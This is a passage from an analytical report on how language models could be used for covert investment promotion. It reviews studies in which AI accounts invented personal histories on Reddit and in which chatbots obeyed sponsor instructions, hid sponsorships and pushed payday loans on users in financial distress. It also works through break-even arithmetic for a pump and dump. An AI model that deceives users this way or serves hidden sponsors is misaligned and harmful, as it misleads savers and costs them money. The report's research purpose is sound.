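A hidden sponsor could already hire human writers, so it matters whether models persuade better than people do. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. The individual studies disagreed a lot, and because the search ended in May 2025, they covered only models from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. On average, models matched people, and people do persuade. That would be enough for the lithium marketer, who could get articles as persuasive as a hired writer's for a cent each.

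Newer models have out-persuaded skilled humans in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text chats about British policy. On a scale of 0 to 100, champion debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional canvassers, including at raising money. People who chatted with the AI gave 21p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while those who chatted with the canvassers gave about 7p more than the control group.

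The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote, nearly 300 words per reply compared with about 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to short, slow replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

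The participants in these studies had agreed to take part in research, unlike readers of covert promotion. The closest test of those readers' situation took place on Reddit, where researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts from November 2024 to March 2025. The accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some of the replies drew on guesses about the reader's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers' draft paper was taken down.

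Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. Of these, 42.9% contained a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession or a life history, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, all of it invented. The comments also relied more heavily on claims to authority and outside sources than human replies on the forum did.

This analysis describes tactics and doesn't measure persuasion. The accounts each won between 6 and 12 "deltas", the forum's marker for a changed mind, but the released comments aren't labelled with the model or method that produced them. Members of r/ChangeMyView also go there to have their minds changed. The case mainly shows that models will readily invent a personal history when the task is to win people over. A model writing a promotion would do the same, for example by posing as a retired engineer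 who has followed lithium for thirty years.

### From a free book to savings

The effect on savings may be smaller. People think harder about £5,000 than about a free novel, and in all the tests with real money, the money was a small bonus that the researchers had provided. Promotion may also improve a reader's opinion of a lithium miner without getting them to buy its shares. In experiments with petitions, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how far AI conversations changed people's attitudes and how far they changed what people did.

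The eBook experiment also made a high figure like 61.2% easier to reach, because everyone had to choose a book and the chatbot only had to influence which one. In the $1 offer, people could decline the product, and persuasion made no measurable difference. Investors can also choose not to buy, so the articles should work best on readers who have already decided to buy a lithium share and are choosing which one.

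Promotion may sway investment choices more than book choices, because readers know what kind of novel they like, but many savers cannot judge a mining company even after they have bought it. Consistent with this, the same model in the DeepMind experiment changed which option people preferred much more for funds than for government policies, and least for health supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chat may have helped people engage with the technical details, but warn that the control materials differed between topics. The chats also raised the share of people who staked their bonus from 52% to 60%, which suggests a modest effect on whether people invest, in addition to the effect on what they choose.

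### From a conversation to an article

Most of the strong results come from chats, in which the model can answer objections and fit its case to the person, as an article can't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when both came from GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The short message was therefore about two-thirds as persuasive as the conversation.

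An 800-word article has room for more claims than a 200-word message, and claims seem to be what persuades people. The article can also use the most effective tactic from the eBook study, making the alternatives look dull. In Choi and colleagues' study, savers changed their choices as much after reading bare percentages as after reading an explanation, so a static recommendation can work with almost no argument.

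The larger loss of persuasive effect outside studies probably comes from readers paying less attention. Study participants are paid to finish the text, while many web readers leave after the headline. But a headline such as "Five lithium stocks analysts are watching" already contains the recommendation, and a reader who skims the article will still see the names of the companies.

### From one exposure to many

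The persuasive effect of AI chats fades over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

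It matters to an election campaign if persuasion fades, because the campaign needs an opinion to last until polling day. It matters much less to someone promoting shares they want to sell, because a reader can buy within minutes and the seller needs the price to stay up only until they have sold their shares. Fading would hurt a trading platform more than a share seller, since the platform needs customers to keep trading.

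Repetition could strengthen or weaken a promotion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found in a quiz experiment that Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less persuasive as people interacted with it repeatedly, while human persuaders did not. People may have learned to discount a persuader they had already dealt with. Readers of the lithium articles could not do this, because the articles would appear on different sites under different names. Coordination helped the fraudsters in Ren and colleagues' simulation, but none of these experiments showed people the same recommendation from several seemingly independent sources, as the lithium campaign would.

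## When the chatbot itself recommends the sponsored product

In the eBook and investment experiments, researchers told the chatbots which product to promote. A sponsor's interest can get into an ordinary chatbot's answers by three routes.

A deployer can use the system prompt to make its chatbot favour certain products, as when a trading app tells its chatbot to favour the funds it earns more on. A deployer can also sell advertising space beside or inside the answer, much as search engines sell space above their results. Finally, many chatbots look up web pages before they answer, and if some of those pages are covert promotions, the chatbot may repeat their content as if it were neutral. In that case the sponsor pays nothing to the company that runs the chatbot, and the company may not know that a sponsor exists.

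### An instruction to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt asked the model to prioritise three sponsoring airlines, drawn at random for each trial, but the model could still recommend another airline. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could offer two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. It also received information about the customer, who might be a neurosurgeon or a warehouse worker.

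Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and whether it disclosed the sponsorship. A third test involved payday lenders, which offer small, short-term loans at very high cost. The table gives the results for five models. Where a cell shows a range, the rate varied with the customer's wealth and whether the model reasoned step by step before answering.

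| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Brought up the sponsored flight unasked | Left out the sponsorship when it did so | Recommended a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | at least 60% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | at least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | at least 60% |
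| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer customers 48.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 recommended it 62 percentage points more often to richer customers, while for Claude Opus 4.5 the gap was 2 points. Gemini 3 Pro also recommended it far more often to richer customers, but Wu and colleagues give both 0% and 27% as its rate for poorer ones, so the size of its gap is unclear. A neurosurgeon can spare an extra $750 more easily than a warehouse worker, but gets nothing for it. If the pattern carries over to investments, the people with the most to invest would get the most biased recommendations.

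In a follow-up, the researchers told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the site would earn. They fitted the results to an equation that amounts to

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission.

Log-odds express a probability, with zero meaning 50% and higher values meaning a more likely recommendation. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight on the cost to the customer, and γ is the weight on the site's earnings. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 and less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. For most models β was positive, so they recommended the more expensive flight less often when it would take a larger share of the customer's wealth. γ was often close to zero, and for several models it was negative.

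Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed it by at most 7. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a human adviser favours a product more as its commission grows, but GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored product about as often when the site stood to earn $14 as when it stood to earn $270. A deployer can therefore bias recommendations with one sentence in the system prompt, and a small commission can produce as much bias as a large one.

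A deployer who wants a chatbot to put customers first can't rely on a one-sentence instruction. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

### Sponsorship that the chatbot leaves out

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in the second test. But across the models, about 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. The system prompts neither asked for secrecy nor mentioned disclosure, so a deployer may get a covert promotion just by not asking for a label.

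Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsor least often of the five models in the table, but was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. It hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for, whereas Grok 4.1 Fast did so more than 90% of the time. A customer would probably prefer an undisclosed mention without a sales pitch to a disclosed one with it. Promotion and non-disclosure need separate tests, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

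The disclosure rates depend heavily on which model grades the answers. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 replies from other models. GPT-4o and its smaller version found undisclosed sponsorship in about a third of the replies, and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, found it in 5%. The graders also disagreed on the simpler question of whether a reply had recommended the sponsored flight, with rates ranging from 47% to 71%. In an early attempt at the replication, the rate was 4.7% because the grading model reached its output limit before giving a verdict. The differences between models in the table are large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

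### Payday loans

The payday-loan test is the closest of these experiments to finance. Wu and colleagues asked ten models to promote two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, when this seemed necessary for the user's benefit. The user then described money trouble, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent, being unable to afford a brother's insulin, or having gambled away all their savings.

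Nine of the ten models recommended a lender in at least 60% of trials, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3 Next reached 100% when they answered with little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended one in at most 1% of trials. All ten had the same instruction, so a model could follow it without promoting the lender.

The researchers also tried the same wording with commercial study websites and a user who wanted help with a maths problem. All the models solved the problem, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini never mentioned the websites, though both recommended payday lenders most of the time. This may be because a user who already has the solution doesn't need a study website, while a loan looks like help to someone who is short of money. If so, the condition about the user's benefit offers little protection, because a product can match the user's request and still be bad for them.

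Maier and colleagues reported higher rates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in 200 of 200 trials, and ten open models, which anyone can download, did so in 958 of 1,000. They counted a reply as a promotion if it contained either lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a careful reply that warned the user against payday loans would also count. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the over-count below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that figure. Even if all 30 were classified correctly, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. The 200 out of 200 is best read as an upper limit, though Wu and colleagues' rates, from a different set of models, suggest that the real figure is still high.

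A model might promote an investment more readily than a payday lender. The researchers chose the two payday lenders partly because models already recognised them as predatory. A small lithium miner has no such reputation, so a model is probably less likely to refuse to mention it. In the flight test, the model also had information showing that the sponsored flight cost twice as much. Share prices don't allow the same comparison, because a share at 50p is not a better buy than one at £5 just because its price is lower. Funds are easier to compare because they publish their charges, but the difference between 0.2% and 1.5% a year looks small, even though it comes to £130 a year on £10,000.

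### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could avoid sponsored recommendations by adding a sentence to their request. Without that sentence, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B.

| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
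| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

When asked for a table, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in none of their 200 trials, down from 53%. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest flight. That instruction alone had reduced the rate to 2.4%, so the table can account for only a small part of the drop.

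For many investments, a saver has no such simple rule to give the chatbot. "Pick the cheapest" works for index funds that track the same market, and a saver choosing between those should ask for it, but it doesn't help someone choose between five lithium companies. A saver could ask for a table of the companies' cash, debts and licences, which would leave less room for enthusiastic prose, but the model would choose the rows and might fill them from promotional articles. People also have to suspect a sponsor before they think of adding any of these instructions, and most people in the eBook experiment did not suspect one.

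Neither study covers the models that most people now use. Maier and colleagues did not test Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Llama or the GPT-5 family, and the newest models they tested were small open ones from spring 2026. The newest models Wu and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5 remain untested. Greater capability also does not reliably lead to better or worse treatment of customers. In the flight test, larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly better in the GPT family, and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

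### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, labelled advertisements appear below the answer for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. A separate system picks each advertisement based on factors including the subject of the conversation and the advertiser's bid. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot influence the answers, and that the chat model doesn't see the advertisement unless the user shares it.

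The business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google has shown advertisements on desktop computers in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, since May 2025. It had added eleven more countries by December 2025, according to Maier and colleagues.

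The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allows approved American advertisers to promote brokerages, investing services and financial planning in ChatGPT, case by case. Outside the United States, financial advertisements need OpenAI's approval. The policy bans promises of guaranteed returns and what it calls alternative investments, giving bullion as an example. It doesn't name cryptocurrency, so it is unclear whether a crypto token counts as an alternative investment.

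The list of permitted services does not include shares of a single company, so the lithium marketer probably could not place an advertisement for the miner. An advertisement for a website of articles about mining might have a better chance. OpenAI may allow educational material about finance if it does not offer financial services, and the articles offer none. They do promote a share, which the policy prohibits, but the review would have to catch this. Automated systems do most of the reviewing, though financial advertisers may face extra checks.

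In April 2026 OpenAI also stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations about financial advice. It still blocks them in conversations about serious financial hardship, which should cover someone who can't pay the rent. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the firm SE Ranking found advertisements on 28.69% of commercial healthcare prompts in ChatGPT and on 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. The April change covered both medical and financial advice, so a saver who asks ChatGPT about pensions may now see a broker's advertisement under the answer.

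A labelled advertisement under an answer is not covert. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found ChatGPT keeps advertisements apart from the generated text, which supports OpenAI's description of the layout. Outsiders would find it harder to check that the answers themselves don't favour advertisers, because they would have to compare answers about the same company before and after it began to advertise.

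### Advertisements inside the answer

Other designs put the advertisement in the text. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose that the model write its answer without considering advertising, and that an auction then place finished, clearly marked advertisements between the paragraphs. Advertisers would bid on broad subjects such as hotels or airlines without seeing what the user had typed. In some rival designs, advertisers bid for influence over the wording while the model is writing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found readers have trouble recognising advertisements that a model has blended into its answer.

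A deployer can check the wording of a finished advertisement once, before anyone sees it. A blended advertisement is different for every user, so the user is the first person to read it. This is a particular problem for investments, where one missing sentence about risk can make an accurate description misleading. Readers also can't tell a blended advertisement from the result of an instruction in the system prompt.

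### Promotions that the chatbot finds on the web

Suppose a saver asks a chatbot which lithium companies analysts favour. The chatbot searches the web and writes an answer from the text of several pages. If three of those pages come from the marketer's 400 articles, the chatbot may report, accurately, that the small miner appears on several watchlists. The saver doesn't see the unfamiliar website or the invented byline, either of which might have raised a doubt. If one of the pages had a "sponsored" label, the chatbot might leave it out.

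Machine-written sites have trouble finding readers, but an article that no person opens can still reach a saver if a search engine ranks it high enough for a chatbot to use. Crypto promoters tried something similar when they posted at the Truth Terminal account, hoping it would mention their coins.

Pouryousef and colleagues studied a related case, in which outside tools return paid items to AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling such tools, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A shopping tool, for example, may return a list of products with a paid one at the top, and the user sees only what the model passes on. In November 2026 the researchers examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. This is a minimum, because they could not look inside servers that require a login.

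Advertising was rare, and only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements the researchers collected were explicitly labelled as sponsored. In 42.2% of cases, they found no label, advertiser's name, reason for showing the item, statement of the commercial relationship, or separation from unpaid results. Almost two-thirds of the links hid their destination. A model can't pass on a label it never received, and Wu and colleagues' flight test shows that models often fail to mention a sponsorship even when the system prompt states it.

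Pouryousef and colleagues found that paid material reaches models without labels, which is one of the conditions for chatbots to repeat promotions of shares or crypto tokens. They did not study investment questions or trace the advertisements into the answers that users read, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### How far young investors trust the answer

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey, conducted on 24 July 2026, of 666 people in Britain aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. AI tools were trusted by 56%, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. With this sample size, each figure could be off by about four points, far less than the gap between AI tools and influencers. A sponsor whose product is recommended by a chatbot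 instead of a finfluencer would therefore reach these investors through a source that nearly twice as many of them trust.

The survey also found that 44% of respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, and 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based only on what an AI told them. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, though it says that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit.

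Nearly three-quarters of respondents knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check the sources it refers to. Checking sources exposes invented facts but can miss a hidden sponsor, because the chatbot may link to one of the marketer's own articles.

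## How promotion turns into profit and loss

Some sponsors profit from persuading readers by earning a commission or fee each time a reader buys a product. Others already own shares and sell them at the higher price that readers' buying creates.

### Earning a fee on each sale

A promoter paid on commission makes a profit equal to the number of customers won times the commission on each, minus the cost of writing the articles and getting people to see them. Suppose a trading platform pays £200 for each new customer, and the promoter spends £40,000 on reaching readers. If hired writers cost another £60,000, the promoter needs 500 customers to break even. If machine-written text costs £400 instead, the promoter needs 202.

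A commission scheme doesn't need a share price to rise, so it can run for years. Customers pay through higher charges and extra trading. Hull and Qi found signs of both in *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, which studies a Nordic platform where investors can follow one another's trades. The platform is affiliated with a large online broker. Finfluencers who later disclosed a tie to the company that manages the platform held and traded more of the broker's own products, and their trading style generated more volume. This brought in more fees but did not earn these finfluencers a better return for the risk they took.

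Following someone on the platform changes what people trade. Each new user automatically followed a rotating set of finfluencers, and chance largely decided which ones, so Hull and Qi could separate influence from shared taste. Following a finfluencer raised the overlap between the follower's portfolio and the finfluencer's by 3.8 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The overlap in sales rose by 4.6 points, but the overlap in purchases rose by only 0.3. Followers copied index funds but not riskier products that use borrowed money. If that holds elsewhere, a finfluencer could more easily move followers into a fund that pays commission than into a small mining company.

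### Selling a holding to the readers

The lithium marketer is running a pump and dump, for which the sum is

profit = shares sold × rise in average sale price − content cost − distribution cost − expected penalty.

The rise is measured from the 50p that the marketer paid. It has to be an average across all the shares sold, because each batch the marketer sells lowers the price for the next, so nobody can sell two million shares in a small company at the day's best price. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost of being caught.

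All the figures in this example are assumptions. The marketer owns 2,000,000 shares, spends £40,000 on distribution, and expects no penalty. Freelance writers who know the industry charge £150 an article. With a language model, each article costs £1, nearly all of it for a quick human check, since generating the text costs about a cent.

| | Hired writers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 articles | £60,000 | £400 |
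| Distribution | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Total cost | £100,000 | £40,400 |
| Rise needed to break even | 5p (10%) | 2.02p (4%) |

The gap depends on the price of £150 an article. At the $7 an article that Clickout's writers reportedly earned, 400 articles would cost a little over £2,000 and the break-even rise would be only 2.1p. Using a model saves a lot only if the alternative is competent financial writing, which a model can now roughly match.

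The rise needed is also larger for a smaller holding, because the same costs are spread over fewer shares.

| Value of the holding | Rise needed with hired writers | Rise needed with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000,000 | 10% | 4% |
| £500,000 | 20% | 8% |
| £250,000 | 40% | 16% |
| £100,000 | 100% | 40% |

Cheap text therefore widens the range of assets that are profitable to promote. If articles can raise a share's price by 8%, hired writers pay off only for holdings above £1.25 million, while a model pays off for holdings above about £505,000. Lowering that threshold much further would mean cutting the distribution budget, which is 99% of the total when a model writes the articles. A campaign with a tenth of the budget may reach too few buyers to move the price.

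Thin trading is the other limit, because shares that few people trade are hard to sell, even though their price is easy to push up. If the lithium miner normally trades 1,100 shares a day, the marketer would need more than seven years to sell the whole holding without a promotion, even if no one else were selling.

Assuming no penalty makes the promotion look more profitable than it is. A 5% chance of losing £1 million is an expected cost of £50,000, which would raise the break-even point with a model from 2p to about 4.5p. Because the text is so cheap, the expected cost of getting caught could easily be the marketer's largest.

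### The paid articles of 2017

Sponsors ran schemes like this with human writers. In April 2017 the SEC (2017) announced fraud charges against 27 companies and people over paid articles that posed as independent analysis on investment websites. They were three public companies, two of their chief executives, seven promotion or communications firms, six people at those firms, and nine writers. More than 250 of the articles included a false statement that the company had not paid the writer. One promotion firm had some of its writers sign agreements not to disclose their pay.

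Seventeen of the 27 settled, for amounts from about $2,200 to nearly $3 million. The largest settlement would eliminate the profit from most campaigns the size of the lithium one, while the smallest would be a minor expense even for the marketer with a £100,000 holding.

domain-b's *US SEC announces crackdown on alleged stock promotion schemes* (2017), a news report, put the number of problem articles at over 450. The SEC's complaint against one promotion firm, Lidingo, alleged that it paid writers for about two and a half years to produce hundreds of bullish articles about its clients. The lithium marketer's 400 articles would nearly match the whole 2017 total, and a model could draft them in a day.

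Courthouse News reported that Lidingo's writers published on Forbes.com, Benzinga and TheStreet, and that one of them, Brian Nichols, posed as "The Swiss Trader", with an invented MBA and physics degree. The SEC (2020) obtained final judgments against Nichols and two others in January 2020, almost three years after it sued.

### What the articles did to trading and prices

Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, measured the effect of articles from the same investigations. A public relations firm had offered Rick Pearson, a regular contributor to the investment website Seeking Alpha, a fee to promote certain shares without disclosing the payment. Pearson went undercover, collected more than a hundred paid articles by other writers, and gave the evidence to the SEC. The researchers added other articles the SEC had identified, for a total of 171 paid articles by 20 authors about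 47 listed companies. They compared these with 334 ordinary articles by the same authors, so that a writer's style or following could not explain any difference.

In the three days from publication, trading volume was more than 50% higher after a paid article than after an ordinary one, measured as the number of shares traded relative to the share's average over the preceding months. The effect was concentrated in companies no larger than those in the smallest tenth on the New York Stock Exchange, and it was greater where private investors held a larger proportion of the shares. It was not significant for the largest companies.

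A 50% increase in trading volume is small for someone with two million shares to sell. If a company normally trades 100,000 shares a day, the increase adds 150,000 shares over three days. Even a marketer who sold every extra share would need more than 13 such bursts to sell everything. Some promotions raised volume far more. Kogan and colleagues quote a later SEC complaint about a drug company, Biozone, whose trading went from about 1,100 shares the day before a paid article to over 4.5 million the day after.

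In the smallest tenth of companies, share prices rose after paid articles and then fell below where they had started. The paper's introduction reports an average gain of 8% over six months, which became a loss of 2.5% after a year. A later analysis, which compares each share with similar ones, reports a peak gain of 13% after about 60 days and a loss of 5% after a year. In larger companies, prices fell from the start, so a sponsor who tried to sell to buyers attracted by the articles would probably have lost money.

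With these figures, the formula for the lithium case gives a profit of £39,600 with a model and a loss of £20,000 with hired writers, if the marketer sells every share at the full 8% rise. At 13%, both campaigns would make money. If the marketer gained only half of the 8% rise on average, even the machine-written campaign would lose £400. A promotion of this strength is close to breaking even, so the cost of text can determine whether anyone attempts it.

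The true effect of an article may be smaller. The SEC tends to pursue cases in which the market reacted strongly. The companies that bought articles also often issued press releases and regulatory filings in the same week, so some of the rise probably came from those. Healthcare companies were the subject of 81% of the paid articles, and news about a drug can move a small company's share price more than news about most businesses.

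Kogan and colleagues also ran a language program on about 350,000 articles from Seeking Alpha and a rival site, Motley Fool, to find others that were probably deceptive. Small companies' share prices rose about 5% in the six months after a flagged article, then fell back to where they had started. Among articles whose status they knew, the program flagged 18, of which 17 were paid, but it missed the other 154 paid articles. The 5% rise is therefore only a rough check on the main result.

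Readers did no better at spotting the paid articles. In their comments, they used the words "fake" or "fraud" no more often for paid articles than for ordinary ones, and they called the paid ones "wrong" less often.

### Galena

Company insiders can profit from covert promotion, as they did at the drug company Galena Biopharma. Galena worked with two promotion firms, one of them Lidingo, and according to a lawsuit there were at least twelve undisclosed promotional articles. Between the summer of 2013 and January 2014, Galena's share price rose from about $2 to over $7. The company sold 17.5 million units of new stock in September 2013, before most of the rise, for $32.6 million, or about $1.86 each. Seven insiders got better prices by selling more than $16 million of their own shares in under a month, starting in mid-January. The price collapsed as news of those sales spread, and by the end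 of 2016 it was back to $2.

Galena was worth about $350 million before the promotion began, and analysts at several investment banks followed it. Evidently, a company large enough to have professional analysts can still be a target for promotion. Kogan and colleagues give the average value of the companies in their paid articles as $7.4 million, which looks like an error, since Galena alone would push the average above that.

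### What the buyers lose

In the lithium case, suppose readers buy all two million shares at an average of 54p and the price then returns to 50p. They have paid £1,080,000 for shares worth £1,000,000. Of the £80,000 they lose, the marketer keeps £39,600 and the other £40,400 covers the campaign's costs. If the price ends 2.5% below its starting point, the average fall reported in the introduction to Kogan and colleagues' paper, the loss is £105,000. Readers will also have bought shares from other shareholders at the raised price, so their total loss would be higher. Trading software that reads news and posts can be misled too, as Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*.

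Records of real trades show larger losses for each investor. *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (Leuz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) matched 470 pump-and-dump schemes with the trading records of over 110,000 customers of a German bank. Nearly 8% of active private investors took part in at least one scheme, and they lost nearly 30% on average. Past trading behaviour and portfolio contents explained who took part better than demographics did.

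A buyer who loses 30% when a price falls back to its starting point must have paid about 43% above that point. If the lithium marketer sold at that price, the profit would be about £388,000 with a model and £329,000 with hired writers. Successful pump and dumps were already well worth running before language models existed, so the schemes that become profitable with cheaper text are mainly weaker ones, which cost each buyer less and are harder to notice.

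The promotion also harms people who never bought the shares, including honest small companies that lose some of their audience. After the SEC's investigation became public, private investors traded less in response to all articles on these sites, including honest ones. The published version of *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan and colleagues, 2023) reports a 23.5% fall in trading volume for small firms. The 2019 version found that the response to Motley Fool articles also fell, although the investigation had not involved that site.

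### Returns from following finfluencers

Research on finfluencers covers many more recommendations, but it seldom establishes who was paid. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* describes a study by Dominik Papies and Jan Jacobsen of about 46,000 videos from 231 YouTube channels, from 2016 to 2022. They used a language model to extract recommendations from the transcripts, then simulated the portfolios of followers who bought the day after each video and held for a year. The median portfolio finished 43 percentage points behind the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

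The recommended assets had usually beaten the market before the video appeared and fell behind it afterwards, so followers were buying late. Subscriber numbers, views and verified status did not help identify the better channels. The portfolios are hypothetical, and real followers may ignore most tips or sell sooner, so the 43 points are a better measure of the advice than of anyone's losses.

*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 million posts by over 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for investors, using a statistical model to separate skill from luck. About 28% of the finfluencers gave advice that beat the market after adjusting for risk, by up to 2.6% a month. The advice of another 17% neither beat nor trailed the market, and that of the remaining 55% trailed it by 2.3% a month, which would compound to about 24% over a year. The skilled finfluencers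 had fewer followers and posted less. The posts date from July 2013 to January 2017, long before machine-written accounts, so AI did not cause the preference for frequent, optimistic advice.

Someone who sincerely likes a rising share will also tend to recommend it near its peak price, so neither study can separate paid enthusiasm from sincere enthusiasm. Their results do help explain why a sponsor would hire a finfluencer, since the accounts with the largest audiences often do not have the best records.

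Followers of finfluencers also report more outright fraud. *Finfluencer Followers and Social Media Scrollers* (Ko, Green and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2024 survey of 2,861 American investors, 26% of whom sometimes or frequently acted on a social media personality's recommendations. Among these followers, 16% said fraudsters had targeted them in the past year, compared with 3% of other investors. Of those targeted, 69% of followers and 26% of other investors lost money. This means about 11% of all followers were targeted and lost money, compared with under 1% of other investors.

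The loss figures come from only about 120 targeted followers and 60 targeted non-followers. The gap in losses remained after Ko and colleagues controlled for age and investment knowledge. Among followers, 72% said they would accept an offer of a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year, compared with 42% of non-followers. The survey cannot show whether finfluencers lead people into fraud or whether people who would accept such an offer are more likely to follow finfluencers.

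## What the law requires of anyone who promotes an investment

The lithium marketer's profit depends on readers not knowing that a large shareholder wants them to buy. Whether hiding that is illegal depends partly on where the readers are. British law restricts who may promote an investment. American law has a narrow rule about payment for articles and a much broader one about fraud. EU law requires people who recommend shares to disclose their interest in them. Suppose in turn that the miner's shares trade on a British, an American and an EU exchange, and that the readers live where the shares trade.

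### Who may promote an investment in Britain

The main British rule, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, prohibits anyone from communicating, in the course of business, an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity. The ban does not apply to an authorised person, which usually means a firm with permission to do financial business, or to content that an authorised person has approved. The Treasury has also created many exemptions. The marketer is not authorised, and no authorised person has approved the articles. Paying a firm to approve them has been harder since February 2024, when most firms began to need specific permission from the FCA to approve other people's promotions.

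The marketer is clearly acting in the course of business. The FCA's *PERG 8.5 In the course of business* requires only a commercial interest, which can be indirect. A holding company that sells a subsidiary meets the test even though selling subsidiaries is not its business. Friends talking in a pub do not meet it, nor do people who post on an internet bulletin board for personal reasons. A campaign that spends £40,000 on distribution is clearly commercial. The case is much less clear for someone with £3,000 in a penny share who has a chatbot write 50 forum posts praising it. That person hopes to profit, but many people praise shares they own without running a business, and the FCA does not set a number of posts or an amount of money above which promotion counts as business.

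The FCA's *Finalised guidance on financial promotions on social media* (2024) interprets the "in the course of business" test broadly. Even if nobody pays for a particular post, an influencer is likely to be acting in the course of business if a platform pays them for views, or if they praise a firm only to gain followers and charge more for later deals.

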